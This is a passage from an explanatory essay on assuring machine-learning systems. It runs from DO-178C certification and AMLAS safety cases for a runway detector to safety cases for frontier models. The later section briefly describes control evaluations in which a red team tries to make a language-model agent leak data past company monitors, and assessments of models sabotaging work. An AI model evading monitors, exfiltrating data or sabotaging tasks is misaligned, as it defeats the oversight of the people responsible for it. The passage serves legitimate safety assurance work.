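Johann Schumann, who wrote the numerical appendix to the 2002 report, later co-wrote *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022). Without building a system, the three went through DO-178C and related standards objective by objective to assess whether a deep network with fixed weights could already comply at Level D, where a failure has only minor effects.

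Their answer depends on where the training takes place. In ordinary software, engineers break high-level requirements into low-level ones, detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as the low-level requirements:

1. System engineers write requirements in ordinary language, such as how reliably a detector must find a sign.
2. They train a network to meet them, outside the software project.
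3. They hand the finished network to the software team as a design to implement.
4. The software team writes code that performs the network's arithmetic, then tests it against the written requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs and on the real hardware.

DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, so developers don't have to trace millions of weights to individual functions, a task Dmitriev and colleagues consider practically impossible. The same written requirements serve as both system requirements and high-level software requirements, which satisfies the objective that one set comply with the other. Planning, version control and quality assurance need no change in principle, although developers have to manage much larger data files.

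A network's weights resemble the settings that DO-178C lets developers keep in a separate data file. However, developers must verify all the behaviour that the file's contents can produce. This is practical for a short configuration table, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

This is a fair reading of the rules, but it works largely because DO-178C sets so few objectives at Level D, 26 compared with 71 at Level A. Almost all the assurance about what the network has learned comes from tests against the written requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not solve the problems of traceability or code coverage. They use the network at a level where the standard doesn't require developers to solve these problems.

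Christensen and colleagues cite a working example, a runway-sign classifier, as evidence that a learned system can follow conventional processes up to Level C. In that 2023 case study, Dmitriev, Schumann and others used two networks of different designs and handled the data more strictly. This is an old method in aviation, where engineers can sometimes support a Level C function with two independent Level D parts. Its weak point is the assumption of independence, because two networks that learned from similar photographs may both fail in the same glare.

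### What Pullum kept

Laura Pullum, lead author of the 2007 guide, later wrote an overview, *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, for an online reference work on systems engineering. She writes that the definitions of verification and validation are the same for AI as for anything else, and that engineers should treat the AI part as a subsystem with its own checks and interfaces. She says many of the techniques and lessons in the books of the 2000s, including her own, are still relevant, but that deep learning has brought problems that remain unsolved.

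The F-15 specification assumed that engineers knew the right output, but Pullum, following a survey of engineers, puts the lack of an "oracle", a source of correct answers, at the top of her overview's list of difficulties. One remedy she mentions is metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs relate to one another. For example, if testers mirror a photograph of a runway, the detected corners should move to the mirrored positions. Testers can check this without knowing where the corners really are.

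Pullum also gives no formula for the amount of training data, whereas the 2002 report gave one in terms of N and W. She writes that there are no strong guarantees about when a data set is large enough, and that it must also cover the conditions of use. She sees several candidate measures of test coverage but no clear best practice.

Her list also includes the principle "change anything, change everything". Retraining a network on a few new images can alter its answers to unrelated images. Mackall and colleagues had described a small version of this as a reason for slow training, since changing one weight can affect the network's response over its whole input range. A project manager may therefore have to repeat the full set of tests after a small update. The overview cites nothing later than 2020, so it offers little on present-day language models.

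### Inheritance or common ancestry

The table matches NASA's advice to its nearest current counterpart.

| NASA advice in 2002 | Current counterpart | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Put the network in the system requirements | System-level requirements for performance and data quality in the ARP6983 draft | A permitted failure rate may join the error limit |
| Put network experts on the team | Data scientists and data engineers in Pullum's overview | Preparing data has become a job of its own |
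| Specify the training set and test on separate data | Data stage of the W-shaped process | Engineers verify the data before training begins |
| Check that the weights survive loading | Second verification, after conversion | Engineers compare outputs as well as files |
| Leave most online learning to further research | Exclusion from the first issue of ARP6983 | Learning in service is outside the standard |
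| Catalogue and protect the records | Configuration management under DO-178C | The records include very large data sets |
| Have an outside body repeat the checks | Separate reviewers, plus approval by the aviation authority | The reviewers may work for the developer |

These similarities could have arisen without anyone copying NASA. The 2002 report drew on general software standards and cited DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. The SAE and EUROCAE committee started from DO-178C and related standards. Two groups that extend the same standards to the same kind of software are likely to produce similar lists.

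The evidence that current standards and safety cases draw directly on NASA's work is limited to a few people and citations. Schumann worked on both the 2002 report and the Level D study, and the study cites the F-15 flight tests as an example of neural-network control. Pullum cites her own guide and Taylor's book. The FAA's distinction between "learned" and "learning" systems closely matches NASA's between pre-trained and online-learning networks, but engineers could easily have arrived at it independently.

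For a deep network with one task, NASA's life-cycle method carries over, with the extra V for learning. Developers of a general-purpose model can keep the same kinds of records and put the same kinds of experts on the team. But they can't start with system requirements for a known use, as NASA's process does.

### Arguing that the checks are enough

A list of required checks doesn't explain why those checks are sufficient. The 2002 sample specification, for example, sets a 15% error limit and separately calls for tests with doubled coefficients, and the reader has to work out that the second requirement supports the first. In a safety case, the developer has to write that reasoning down. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

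In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for building such an argument around a learned component. They called it AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, and each produces both evidence and a piece of the argument. For a runway detector, they would look like this:

1. **Scope:** engineers state what the detector must do in this aircraft, and which hazards it could contribute to.
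2. **Requirements:** they turn this into measurable targets, such as missing the runway on fewer than 1% of approaches.
3. **Data:** they justify the choice of images for training and testing.
4. **Learning:** they justify the design of the network and how they trained it.
5. **Verification:** they test it on images that the training team has not seen.
6. **Deployment:** they show that it still meets the targets in the aircraft, and that the aircraft can cope when it is wrong.

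Most of the evidence in a safety case would be familiar to the F-15 team. The case also includes a reason for each link in the argument, which a reviewer can challenge. For example, it should include the reason 1% is low enough.

Christensen and colleagues describe an unusually strong example from earlier work on collision avoidance. The developers wrote an assurance case for a network with a table of corrections, and tied each piece of evidence to an objective in the forthcoming SAE standard. Few other learned components have such a complete specification to base an assurance case on.

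### Safety cases for frontier models

The first stage of AMLAS can't be completed for a general-purpose model, because nobody has specified which system the model will be used in. Researchers have therefore built safety cases around a few catastrophic outcomes. In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent the catastrophe, that the model would behave well even if it could cause harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have assessed it as safe.

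The argument from control resembles the F-15 team's assumption that the research processor could send a hardover at any time. In January 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case of this kind for a language-model agent working inside an AI company. A red team tries to make the model leak data past the company's monitors. If the red team fails, the company argues that the model would also fail if it tried to leak data itself. The argument requires evidence that the red team is at least as good at the attack as the model, and that the controls in the test match those in use.

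Developers have begun to publish arguments of this type about real models. In October 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that its deployed models would sabotage important work, and judged it very low but not negligible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the assessment and agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning.

Safety cases have critics with long experience of other industries. In 2011 Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to find the evidence they are looking for. She wanted analysts to look for ways it could be unsafe. An earlier example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and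 prevented the loss. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open, and a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined work on the safety case.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a good case includes the arguments against itself. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020 that developers should record each serious doubt, or "defeater", and show how they resolved it. This makes omissions easier to see, but the developers still choose which doubts to record. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, so outside review is not enough unless the reviewer looks hard for faults and can refuse approval.

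### Who repeats the checks

DO-178C is less strict about independence than the 2002 report, which called for an outside organisation. It requires independence for 30 of the 71 objectives that apply at Level A but only two of the 26 at Level D, and another person in the same company can often provide it. The aviation authority provides stronger protection because it can refuse approval and keep the aircraft on the ground.

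Outside reviewers of general-purpose models have usually depended on the developer's cooperation. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let it examine the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about training. METR couldn't verify all those answers, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic still released the model.

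California legislators have tried to require some outside review. SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits of the largest models from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, coincidentally the same amount as NASA's old threshold for independent checks. SB 53, a narrower law passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but not to commission an audit.

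The EU went further in its 2025 code of practice, which developers can choose to sign. The code calls for independent outside evaluation of the most capable models, unless a developer can show that its model is as safe as one already assessed or can't find a qualified evaluator. Under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can demand access to a model and require its withdrawal from the market.

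| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's independent body | The products of every stage | Separate organisation with no stake | Could run the official acceptance test |
| Aviation authority | Project records and test results | Public authority | Can refuse approval |
| METR on GPT-5 | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's answers | Separate organisation, but OpenAI approved the report | None |
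| European Commission | Can demand documents and access to the model | Public authority | Can require withdrawal |

A reviewer also can't repeat every step for a large model, the way NASA's independent body was supposed to. Repeating a $100 million training run would cost about another $100 million. The reviewer can rerun tests, inspect logs and data records, and try new attacks. For a runway detector with a fixed task and a private test set, these checks come close to what NASA asked for. For a general-purpose model, the aim still applies, but the reviewer needs new methods and legal rights of access.

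Qualified reviewers are scarce too. Even NASA's 2007 guide came from the company that had written the F-15's neural-network software.
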